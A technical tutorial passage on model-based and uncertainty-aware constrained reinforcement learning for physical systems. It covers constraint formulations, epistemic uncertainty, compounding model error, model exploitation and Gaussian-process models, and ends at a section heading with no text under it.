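# Model-based and uncertainty-aware constrained reinforcement learning

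## Constraints, learned models and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot, perhaps the position and speed of every joint), chooses an action, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the task is going. The environment then moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by adjusting its policy to make the total reward as high as possible.

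Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, and on a physical machine an error can break something or hurt someone. Constrained reinforcement learning therefore adds a second signal, which marks unsafe events, and limits how much of it the agent may accumulate. In model-based methods, the agent learns how its environment responds, so it can reject a plan that would exceed the limit before trying it. The learned model will be wrong in places, so uncertainty-aware methods estimate where and have the agent act cautiously there.

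### The constrained Markov decision process

Most of this work uses a formalism that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. The environment follows

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \omega_t,$$

where $f$ is the dynamics, unknown to the agent, and $\omega_t$ is random noise. Each step yields a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and a cost $c(s_t,a_t) \ge 0$. For a policy $\pi$, let $J_r(\pi,f)$ be the expected total reward over an episode and $J_c(\pi,f)$ the expected total cost. The agent must solve

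$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi, f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, f) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the budget. Some authors sum over a fixed number of steps. Others sum forever and multiply the term at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that later events count for less.

Constraints on expected cost are appealing partly because they are convenient. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so the same methods can estimate both. An algorithm can treat "reward minus $\lambda$ times cost" as a single reward and raise or lower $\lambda$ until the expected cost is within the budget.

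The designer chooses what counts as a cost. In the benchmark *CRAX* (2026), an agent incurs a fixed cost for exceeding a speed limit, touching the ground with a restricted limb or leaving the permitted region. It also incurs a cost for rising above a height threshold, which increases the higher it goes. The simplest and most common choice is a cost of 1 at every unsafe step and 0 otherwise. The total cost of an episode is then the number of unsafe steps, and without discounting, the constraint $J_c \le d$ limits the expected value of that number.

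A limit on expected cost is weaker than it sounds. Suppose one delivery robot brushes a wall for one step in every episode, while another avoids the wall in 99 episodes out of 100 and scrapes along it for 100 steps in the remaining one. If each step of contact has a cost of 1, both robots have an expected cost of 1 per episode. Both therefore satisfy a budget of 1, although the first has an unsafe step in every episode and the second in only 1% of them.

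The budget does say something about probability when it is small. The chance that at least one step is unsafe cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual steps, so

$$P(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \;\le\; \sum_t P(s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

A budget of 0.01 therefore keeps at least 99% of episodes free of violations, while a budget of 1 or more allows a violation in every episode. Experiments customarily use budgets far above 1. *OmniSafe* (2023), a library of safe-learning algorithms, sets the budget at 25 per episode on the simulated robot tasks of Safety Gymnasium. An unconstrained policy-gradient learner averages a cost of about 201 on one of those tasks, so 25 is a large reduction but still far from avoiding every collision. Discounting further weakens the link between the budget and the probability of a violation, since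 at $\gamma = 0.99$ a collision at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total cost.

A stricter requirement applies to every state. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, write it as $h(s_t) \le 0$ for all $t$, where $h$ is positive exactly in the forbidden states, such as those where a car overlaps an obstacle. Safe episodes then cannot offset an unsafe one. A chance constraint falls between the two requirements in strictness, and requires the whole trajectory to stay in the safe set with probability at least $1-\delta$. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that a constraint on a suitably chosen cost can imply a chance constraint, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

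Expected safety and almost-sure safety are the same when $d = 0$, because costs are never negative and an expected total of zero therefore means a total of zero with probability 1. *SB-TRPO* (2025) therefore sets the tolerance of all its baseline algorithms to 0 and reports the probability of a safe episode beside the average cost. Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints tend to lower the reward because they rule out more policies.

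### Safe at the end, or safe all along

A learning agent runs through many policies before it settles on one, which leaves open which of them the constraint covers. One reading asks only that the final policy keep to the budget. The other, safe exploration, asks it of the policy $\pi_n$ in every training episode $n$:

$$J_c(\pi_n, f) \le d \quad \text{for all } n.$$

An agent that trains in a simulator only needs to satisfy the constraint after training, since simulated crashes hurt nobody. An agent that learns on the road or on a factory floor also needs to satisfy it during training. Most of the well-known algorithms offer only the first kind of safety. Wachi and colleagues list algorithms for the expected-cost constraint, and of those that learn by interacting with the environment, only DOPE has a guarantee during training. Several others have a guarantee after convergence, and most have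 no formal guarantee of either kind.

Benchmarks have encouraged this by reporting mainly how the finished policy behaves. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes a separate score for the training phase, based on the longest runs of consecutive unsafe steps, and its results show that a method can do well on this score and still produce a poor policy. On a task in which a robot circles inside a boundary, constrained policy optimization, a standard model-free algorithm, had the mildest training violations of five methods (0.57) but finished with a return of −0.36, so it had learned next to nothing useful. A constrained version of soft actor-critic had a worse training score of 0.71 but reached a return of 25.73. An agent that barely moves is easy to keep safe, so training-time safety scores should be reported together with the reward.

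### Learning in a model

The algorithms in that comparison are model-free: they improve the policy directly from what happened in the real environment. A model-based agent puts a step in between. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, describe a loop that nearly all such methods share:

1. The agent acts and records transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed.
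2. It fits a dynamics model to the record, meaning a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. If the reward and cost functions are also unknown, it fits those too.
3. It uses the model to choose its behaviour. It may plan a few steps ahead before each action, or train a policy on long simulated trajectories, called rollouts, that the model generates step by step.
4. It acts in the real environment again, adds the new transitions to the record, and refits.

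The third step can improve safety. A rollout in which the simulated robot hits a person uses only computation and harms no one, and the agent can learn from it to avoid the manoeuvre. The method by As and colleagues is designed around learning from simulated accidents instead of real ones.

The loop also needs less real experience. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a tutorial review by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, describes model-free learning as data-hungry and model-based learning as typically needing fewer samples. When interactions can do harm, needing fewer of them makes training safer. The *OmniSafe* training runs last ten million steps, which is 10,000 Safety Gymnasium episodes of 1,000 steps each. An agent that exactly met the budget of 25 in every episode would still accumulate 250,000 units of cost. With a hundredth as many episodes, it would accumulate 2,500. This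 is why *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) compares algorithms by total cost over the whole of training as well as by cost per episode.

Model-free learning can stay within a constraint during training, but it needs a lot of data. Mestres and colleagues prove that their model-free algorithm, started from a safe policy, keeps its violation below a small bound with high probability. The number of rollouts their proof requires for each policy update grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated sampling error, so halving the error requires four times as many rollouts. They trained policies for their humanoid robot and drone in simulation, then transferred the finished policies to the hardware. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, name sample efficiency and safety as the two barriers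 to training during deployment. Learned models are meant to address both, but this depends on the model being accurate where it matters, or on the agent being able to tell where the model may be wrong.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the process is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the predictor lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who speaks no Swahili may put the odds at fifty-fifty in both cases. They can look the word up in a dictionary, but no amount of study will tell them how the coin will land.

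In the CMDP, the noise $\omega_t$ is the source of aleatoric uncertainty, and the agent's ignorance of $f$ is epistemic uncertainty. The agent cannot reduce the noise, and the expectation in $J_c$ already averages over it. Ignorance of $f$ is a reason to collect data, which can reduce it, and to act cautiously in the meantime. An agent that confused the two might keep returning to a gusty part of its course to learn to predict the gusts, even though more data would not help.

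The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the agent can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature to the data can separate outcomes that had looked random. For example, if a car records only its position and speed, its skids on an icy road will seem random. Adding a surface-temperature sensor would let it learn to predict part of that variation.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) raises a sharper objection to the textbook description of epistemic uncertainty as "reducible by more data". In Young's example, there are two locations and one hidden fact. Every observation at the first location is a fair coin toss regardless of the hidden fact, while a single observation at the second location reveals it. An agent that samples only at the first location learns nothing about the fact even after a million observations, though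 its uncertainty is epistemic. Young argues that we should ask which data would reduce the uncertainty. If a small fraction $\eta$ of the samples comes from the second location, the number of samples needed to learn the fact grows like $1/\eta$. This matters for safety because a cautious agent gathers data only where it already believes it is safe.

### The set of plausible models

To act on epistemic uncertainty an agent needs it as a number at every state and action. The usual device is a model with two outputs: a best prediction $\mu(s,a)$ of the next state and a standard deviation $\sigma(s,a)$, which is small near past data and should be large far from it. Gaussian processes produce both by a formula, and ensembles of neural networks approximate $\sigma$ by how much their members disagree. From the two outputs one builds the set of plausible models,

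$$\mathcal{F} = \{\tilde f : |\tilde f(s,a) - \mu(s,a)| \le \beta\,\sigma(s,a) \text{ for all } s, a\},$$

with the inequality applied to each coordinate of the state. The factor $\beta$ sets how wide a margin to allow. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, call the model well-calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true $f$ lies inside this band at every state and action at once. They also intersect the sets from successive episodes, so that a model once ruled out stays out.

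If a policy satisfies $J_c(\pi,\tilde f) \le d$ for every plausible model $\tilde f$ in $\mathcal{F}$, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains the true dynamics, then the policy also stays within the budget in reality. The agent can therefore judge a policy by its worst-case cost over $\mathcal{F}$ without finding out which model is the true one.

Suppose a model predicts that a braking car will stop 0.5 metres short of a wall. With $\sigma = 0.2$ metres and $\beta = 2$, the plausible stopping points lie between 0.1 and 0.9 metres short of the wall, so the agent may brake as planned. With $\sigma = 0.3$ metres, they range from 1.1 metres short of the wall to 0.1 metres past it, so the agent must brake earlier even though the predicted stopping point is the same.

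If the width $\beta\sigma$ is too small somewhere, the true dynamics can fall outside the set and the guarantee fails without warning. If it is too large, almost any policy looks dangerous under some model in the set, and the agent cannot act. Yang and colleagues require every state to be safe and do not use probabilities. Their uncertain model assigns each state-action pair a set of possible next states, and an action is acceptable only if the agent could continue safely from every one of them.

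### Why some knowledge has to come first

The agent has no data before its first interaction, so the initial set of plausible models must come from prior knowledge. Without that knowledge, safety cannot be guaranteed from the first step, because the agent can learn that an action is dangerous only by taking it.

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, prove a precise version of this claim. They study a continuous-time system whose velocity is the sum of an unknown drift and a term through which the controller acts. If the system is on the edge of the safe region and the controller observes only the current state, no policy can ensure zero violations, even if the effect of the controls is fully known, because for any action some drift would carry the system over the edge.

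Surprisingly little is needed to avoid this result. An arbitrarily short stretch of history is enough to determine the current velocity. Ray and colleagues combine this with rough knowledge of how the controls act (that turning the wheel left turns the vehicle left, and bounds on how strongly) to construct a controller that always keeps the system in the safe set. The construction assumes that the controller can observe the full state and apply as large a correction as it needs, but real actuators have limits.

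Reinforcement learning methods usually require more than this. Many assume a safe initial policy. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) does so after noting that an agent with no information cannot avoid violations with high probability. Vignola and colleagues require at least one policy whose expected cost stays below $d$ by a fixed margin in every initially plausible model. The margin matters because an agent whose only known policy uses the whole budget has none left for exploration.

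A simulator can supply the starting knowledge if someone can bound its error. Wendl and colleagues write this bound as $|f - \mu_0| \le u$, where $\mu_0$ is the simulator and $u$ is the largest gap between it and reality at each state and action. This again gives a set of plausible models, with $u$ in place of $\beta\sigma$. They started with a policy trained in a physics simulator and continued learning on a real remote-controlled race car running at 60 Hz. Over five runs, the car roughly doubled the initial policy's reward and stayed within its cost budget throughout. The weak point of this approach is that an engineer has to supply $u$ from tests or judgement.

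Logged data are the remaining common source. Training on them requires no interaction with the system, so it does no harm. Wendl and colleagues trained one of their starting policies this way, from two million recorded transitions. But someone had to operate the system to collect the data, and the agent can learn from them only about the situations they cover. Yang and colleagues observe that such data are often scarce in safety-critical tasks.

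Even with a good start, an agent can't move beyond what it already knows if experience in one place teaches it nothing about another. Yang and colleagues prove this for state-wise constraints. Once an agent has reached the largest region it can certify under its current model, it can expand only by ruling out some of the possible transitions outside that region, but all its data come from inside. It therefore has to assume some continuity in the dynamics. The usual assumption is a Lipschitz bound, a constant $L$ such that two state-action pairs a distance $x$ apart lead to next states at most $Lx$ apart. With $L = 2$, an untried action 0.1 units from a tried one leads to a state within 0.2 units of the one already observed, and if everything in that range is safe, the agent can try it. Young's two locations have no such connection, so a million observations at one of them give the agent no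 information about the other.

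## How errors in a learned model lead to constraint violations

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall. Its brakes can slow it by at most 4 m/s², but the dynamics model fitted to its earlier drives predicts 5 m/s². A car that decelerates at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$ needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, which is 10 metres according to the model. The planner therefore starts braking 10 metres from the wall. The car actually needs 12.5 metres, so it hits the wall at $\sqrt{10^2 - 2\cdot 4\cdot 10} \approx 4.5$ m/s.

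Measuring the speed again during the manoeuvre would not have helped. After half a second the agent could see that it was going faster than predicted, but the brakes were already fully on. To stop in time, it had to brake at least 12.5 metres from the wall, and at that point it had not started braking and had no sign that the model was wrong.

The direction of the error matters as much as its size. With a learned deceleration of 3 m/s², the car would have started braking 16.7 metres from the wall and stopped about 4 metres short of it, losing only a little time.

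This model would probably have passed a routine accuracy test. Over a step of 0.1 seconds, its prediction is off by 5 millimetres in position and 0.1 m/s in speed. After 20 steps, when the car has stopped in the model, the position error would be 2 metres if no wall were in the way.

### How small errors compound

The same growth occurs whenever a model runs on its own predictions. Let $\hat s_t$ be the predicted state and $s_t$ the real one, starting from the same state, with the same actions and no noise, and let $e_t = \|\hat s_t - s_t\|$. Suppose the learned dynamics $\hat f$ are never wrong by more than $\epsilon$ in one step, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics $f$ in the state. Adding and subtracting $f(\hat s_t, a_t)$ gives

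$$e_{t+1} \le \|\hat f(\hat s_t,a_t) - f(\hat s_t,a_t)\| + \|f(\hat s_t,a_t) - f(s_t,a_t)\| \le \epsilon + L\,e_t.$$

Each step adds a fresh error of at most $\epsilon$ and multiplies the old error by at most $L$. Starting from $e_0 = 0$, after $H$ steps

$$e_H \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $\epsilon H$ when $L = 1$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ the bound takes these values:

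| $L$ | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves the result for random dynamics as well, and shows that it is tight when the dynamics are linear and deterministic. In this version, $L$ can be the smaller of the environment's constant and the model's, so forcing the network to be smooth can slow the growth. But if the environment reacts sharply to small changes, a smooth network cannot fit it well, and $\epsilon$ increases instead.

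The bound also assumes that $\epsilon$ holds throughout the rollout. The agent can only measure the error on held-out data from policies it has already run, and a new policy visits new states. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, measured how changing the policy affects the error by training a model on one policy's data and testing it on later policies. The error rose as the policies moved away from the one that had collected the data, though more slowly when the model had more training data.

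### From state errors to cost errors

A constraint limits cost, so an error in the predicted states matters through its effect on $J_c$. The standard result on this effect is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002 for problems with finitely many states.

Suppose the model's distribution over next states is within $\epsilon_m$ of the true one in total variation, meaning that the two never differ by more than $\epsilon_m$ in the probability they give to any event. One can then simulate the model and the real system side by side so that at each step they separate with probability at most $\epsilon_m$. By step $t$ they have separated with probability at most $t\epsilon_m$. Until then they incur the same costs, and afterwards their costs differ by at most $c_{\max}$ per step, where $c_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of a step. Summing over an episode of $H$ steps,

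$$|J_c(\pi,\hat f) - J_c(\pi,f)| \;\le\; c_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\epsilon_m \;\le\; \tfrac12\, c_{\max}\,\epsilon_m H^2.$$

The discounted version by Janner and colleagues also grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats this squared horizon as a major problem of model learning. For an episode of 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, guaranteeing a cost prediction to within 5 units would require $\epsilon_m = 0.00001$, and no learned model of a robot is guaranteed to be that accurate.

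Smoothness gives a better bound where it applies. If the cost changes by at most $L_c$ per unit of distance between states, then the cost error is at most $L_c$ times the sum of the state errors $e_t$. With discounting, Asadi and colleagues obtain

$$\frac{\gamma\, L_c\, \epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)},$$

which is finite as long as $\gamma L < 1$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_c = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is 99 when $L = 1$ and only 9 when $L = 0.9$.

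The usual 0-or-1 cost is not smooth, so a state error of one centimetre can flip it. Total variation is also of little help for a precise machine, because two deterministic predictions one millimetre apart already have a total variation distance of 1. For such systems, comparing the state error with the distance to the unsafe region is more useful. If every predicted state is farther from that region than the state error $e_t$, the real trajectory is safe too.

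### When the dynamics keep errors small

When $L$ is below 1, old errors shrink at every step, and the total never exceeds $\epsilon/(1-L)$ however long the rollout. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested this on simulated linear systems with three state variables. They varied the eigenvalues, since a disturbance dies out if their size is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. On clearly stable systems the prediction error soon levelled off. It grew quickly as the eigenvalues approached 1, and above 1 it diverged too fast to plot. The system's dynamics influenced the error more than anything else they varied, including the noise, the data and the type of network.

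The policy is part of those dynamics. A car that always steers back towards the middle of the lane will correct a small position error within seconds, while the same car with its wheel held fixed will drift further off. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this effect to bound the error in total reward. Its bound has the same form as the smooth bound above, but replaces $L$ with a factor for how strongly the policy and the learned model together shrink the difference between two states.

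That helps a walking robot on flat ground, but it helps less with the robot's safety constraint. $L$ is very large near contacts and tipping points, which are often the events the constraint is meant to prevent. For example, a difference of a millimetre in where a foot starts may determine whether it clears a step or catches it and the robot falls.

### Optimisation finds the errors

So far the plan was fixed and only the model was wrong. In practice, the agent uses the model to choose the plan, which makes the model's errors considerably more harmful.

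Suppose ten candidate plans each have a true cost of 30 against a budget of 25. The model's cost predictions are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 5. Each plan then has a 16% chance of a predicted cost of 25 or less, and the chance that at least one of the ten looks admissible is

$$1 - 0.84^{10} \approx 0.82.$$

The optimiser chooses from the plans that look admissible, so in about 82% of cases it accepts a plan that exceeds the budget. A larger search makes this worse. A plan with a true cost of 40 has about a 0.13% chance of looking admissible, but among 1,000 such plans there is a 74% chance that at least one will.

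This is model exploitation, in which optimisation finds policies that look good only because the model is wrong about them. It can happen even when the model's errors average zero across all candidates, because the optimiser keeps the candidates with low predicted costs, and the errors among those are mostly underestimates. The example exaggerates the effect in one respect, since similar plans share much of their error and so don't give the optimiser ten separate chances to find an underestimate. On the other hand, an optimiser that follows the model's gradients moves towards whatever lowers the predicted cost, including the model's mistakes.

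New data correct a mistake in the model only after the agent has acted on that mistake. The agent runs the plan, experiences the bad outcome, and refits the model, but the next search may find a plan that relies on a different mistake. In ordinary reinforcement learning this wastes some time, but when an agent must stay safe throughout training, each correction comes only after a constraint violation.

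Even when there is only one plan to consider, model errors are dangerous because maximizing reward pushes the plan up against the constraint. A constraint only matters if the agent could earn more reward by breaking it. The car arrives sooner if it brakes later, so the best plan that the model allows stops exactly at the wall. If more reward always comes with more cost, the best plan under the model has a predicted cost of exactly $d$. The true cost is $d$ plus the prediction error, so if that error is equally likely to be positive or negative, half of such plans exceed the budget. A more accurate model makes the excess smaller but not less frequent.

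Model errors usually do less harm in unconstrained problems. The slope of a smooth reward function is zero at its peak, so a slightly wrong policy loses very little reward. At a constraint boundary, the cost usually has a nonzero slope, and any step in the wrong direction violates the constraint. The remedy is to leave a margin between the predicted cost and the budget. With a standard deviation of 5, a plan needs a predicted cost of about 16.8 to have a 95% chance of staying within a budget of 25, before any allowance for selection.

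### Errors in the learned cost

The agent may also have to learn which states are unsafe, and it has few unsafe examples to learn from. These become rarer as its behavior improves. If an agent exactly meets a budget of 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, a cost model that always predicts "safe" would be right 97.5% of the time without ever identifying an unsafe state.

In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) study an agent that plans with a learned world model on Safety Gymnasium tasks. Early in training, the model's short-range cost predictions were too optimistic, which they attribute to the imbalance between safe and unsafe data. On a simple navigation task, the planning agent learned the movement quickly but the costs more slowly, so it could plan competently before it had learned what to avoid.

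A standard practice in reinforcement learning can add to the optimism. Algorithms often train several value estimates and use the smallest, because an overestimated reward misleads the agent. For costs, underestimation is the dangerous error. When Latyshev and colleagues used the smallest of several estimates of future cost as a training target, the agent committed dangerous violations. Using the largest led to overestimates and worse solutions, so they settled on the average.

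*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed training set. A dynamics model trained without these events has gaps where they occur. For example, if the training data contain no skids, the model will predict that the tyres grip even when the car would skid.

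### Accurate models that control badly

Training the model until its test error is small may not prevent these problems, because test error is an average over the data and control can depend on a handful of states. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem objective mismatch. An agent trains its model to predict the next state, then uses it to earn reward, and accurate prediction does not ensure high reward.

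They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, and compared each model's likelihood (how probable it makes the recorded next states) with the reward it earned when used for planning. On data from expert trajectories, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. There was no clear trend on data covering the whole state space.

They also deliberately altered a cart model that earned a reward of 176. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward while penalising any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. In the example they plot, the planned actions changed noticeably at only one point along the trajectory. Because the attack was deliberate, it does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model, but it does show that a good test score cannot rule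 one out.

For a constraint, a model's accuracy matters most near the boundary. A model accurate to a millimetre on open floor but only to half a metre beside walls can have a lower average error than one accurate to five centimetres everywhere, yet it is more dangerous because its large errors occur where a robot could hit a wall.

One response is to give more weight to the states that matter. Lambert and colleagues weighted training examples by how close they lay to the optimal trajectory, and the agent learned the cart task from less data. However, the method requires knowing the optimal trajectory in advance, and control got worse when the training data lay too close to it, because the model could no longer handle small deviations. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the alternatives and concludes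 that the best way to learn the model is still unresolved. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) raises the same concern about models of human behaviour used to train robots.

Latyshev and colleagues used a world model trained to predict rewards, costs and future values without reconstructing the observations. Adding a reconstruction task lowered the reward and did not improve safety. Focusing the model on the task plausibly reduces the mismatch, but it also makes the model's predictions of danger depend on the few unsafe examples in the data.

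### Shorter rollouts

In 2019 Janner and colleagues proposed an algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), with a simple way to limit compounding error. Earlier methods had often simulated long episodes from the starting state. MBPO starts each rollout from a state the agent has visited in the real environment and runs the model for only $k$ steps, so the agent learns from many short branches.

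In their analysis, model error adds a term that grows in proportion to the rollout length $k$, while the penalty for starting from states chosen by an older policy shrinks as $\gamma^k$. With their first, worst-case constants, the best choice was $k = 0$, or not using the model at all. The analysis favoured short rollouts only after they put in the measured growth of model error under new policies.

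On a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. A fixed length of 1 step kept much of the benefit, 200 steps did worse, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as a leading model-free algorithm did after 3 million. Tests for model exploitation found none. On the hopping task, returns in the model closely tracked real returns, and in the other environments the model tended to underestimate them. All of these experiments measured reward in tasks without a cost constraint.

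Short rollouts became common practice. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) later built on MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adjusting rollout length to match.

### How far models can see now

Recent measurements show that long rollouts are sometimes usable, but their errors vary enormously with the system and the type of model. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of world model by giving them ten true states and having them predict the next 90 without correction. On a rotating rigid body, a network that models rates of change had a mean squared error of about 0.0000001, against 0.084 for the recurrent model from DreamerV3, a widely used world-model agent. On the video game Pong, the same rate-of-change network was the worst of the four, with an error of 2,684 against 333 for the best. Its error there started low but grew exponentially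 with the length of the rollout, so a short test would have been misleading. On a task with a spinning object, errors fell late in the rollout, probably because the object came to rest.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) used much longer rollouts with models trained on fixed logs of data. In a plain network, the predicted states diverged after around 10 steps. Layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals to a fixed size, kept the states bounded by limiting how far the prediction could move in one step. Bounded predictions can still be wrong, so the method also stopped each rollout where an ensemble of 100 models disagreed more than it did anywhere in the data. With both measures, rollouts commonly ran for 64 to 512 steps.

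These long rollouts improved the policies. A rollout that stops early has to use a learned estimate of all the reward after that point, and in the experiments that estimate was often far too high. A stricter cut-off that kept rollouts short reduced the average score on 12 locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 22.5. The method still did poorly on maze navigation with a four-legged robot, where the data covered only narrow corridors and the contacts were hard to model.

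Other designs predict a whole block of steps at once, so the model never runs on its own output and its errors don't feed back into later predictions. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) does this for humanoid control, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does it with a diffusion model after finding severe compounding error in one-step models at horizons of up to five steps. If the real system is unstable, however, its state 50 steps ahead is still extremely sensitive to its current state, and the network has to learn that sensitive function directly. *SkyJEPA* (2026) keeps the step-by-step rollout but predicts in a latent space, where errors for a quadrotor accumulated more slowly than in the original state variables.

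The kind of model error affects safety, as well as its size. *LeHami* (2026) separates rollout error into a constant offset, a wrong amount of variation, and a loss of correlation with the truth. For a simulated pendulum after 30 steps, loss of correlation made up 98% of a standard latent model's error. The model's predictions still varied about as much as the real motion. Such a rollout looks realistic but has the pendulum in the wrong place at a given moment. For a mass on a spring, the predictions of two models without built-in physics followed the real motion closely but varied too little. A predicted mass that swings less than the real one may stay inside a limit that the real one crosses.

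### What a short view misses

Short rollouts are enough for MBPO because it uses the model only to generate useful training examples, but judging safety requires predicting constraint violations that may be many steps away. At 10 m/s, three steps of 0.1 seconds cover 3 metres. If the car in the opening example predicts only that far ahead and brakes when the wall comes within that distance, it hits the wall at 8.7 m/s even with a perfect model, nearly twice as fast as the car with the wrong brakes.

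Latyshev and colleagues encountered this problem with a planner that looked three steps ahead. When it counted only the costs predicted within those steps, it could detect violations too late. They estimated that a limit of one unsafe step per plan would allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. Much lower limits kept the agent safe but considerably reduced its reward.

A planner can account for costs beyond its planning horizon by adding a learned estimate of all later cost, but that estimate has its own errors. Early in training the policy was unsafe, so the estimated future cost was high and the planner rejected almost every plan, which left the agent with little new experience to learn from. The method therefore drops the fixed limit and compares each plan with the predicted cost of the current policy. On one navigation task the trained agent averaged a cost of 1.5 per episode,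 against 52.3 for a similar planner that ignored costs, with almost the same reward. Its cost over the 5 million steps of training averaged 0.0133 per step, or about 66,500 in total, so most of the improvement in safety came late in training.

Stopping a rollout where the model becomes unreliable, as Ni and colleagues do, has a related drawback for cost prediction. A cautious agent has the least data about dangerous regions, so rollouts heading into them will tend to stop at the edge. The predicted cost then leaves out any collision beyond that point, and unless something else accounts for it, the plan will have a lower predicted cost than one that stays in familiar regions.

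## Gaussian-process models and their error bounds

Building a set of plausible models requires a prediction and a standard deviation at every state and action. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions, and conditioning it on recorded transitions gives both in closed form. Under certain assumptions, a theorem converts the standard deviation into an error bound that holds at all inputs simultaneously. Many guarantees in safe model-based learning depend on this theorem, but its assumptions are harder to meet than they appear.

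### Fitting a GP to transitions

Write $z = (s,a)$ for a state-action pair. The agent usually fits a separate GP to each coordinate of the next state. The designer supplies a starting guess $\mu_0(z)$, which may be a simulator's prediction or simply zero, and a kernel $k(z,z')$, which specifies how closely the guess's error at $z$ should resemble its error at $z'$. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

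$$k(z,z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length-scale $\ell$ sets how fast it falls.

After $n$ transitions, let $y$ be the vector of observed next-state values, $m$ the starting guesses at the same inputs, $K$ the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of recorded inputs, and $k_n(z)$ the vector of kernel values between $z$ and each of them. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the noise variance that the model assumes. The prediction and its variance are

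$$\mu_n(z) = \mu_0(z) + k_n(z)^\top (K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}(y - m),$$

$$\sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_n(z)^\top (K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} k_n(z).$$

The prediction at $z$ is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the prior mean's errors on the observed data. The variance is its prior value, $k(z,z)$, minus the amount explained by the data.

Take a single input dimension with $\ell = 1$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.01$, and suppose the only observation came out 0.5 above the starting guess:

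| Distance from the observation | Correction to the guess | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

The observation has almost no effect two length-scales away. A second observation at distance 1 would lower $\sigma$ midway between the two from 0.48 to 0.19.

The observed values $y$ do not appear in the variance formula, so for a fixed kernel and noise level, $\sigma$ depends only on where the agent collected its data. It stays just as small when the observations vary far more than expected under the kernel.

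### A bound for every input at once

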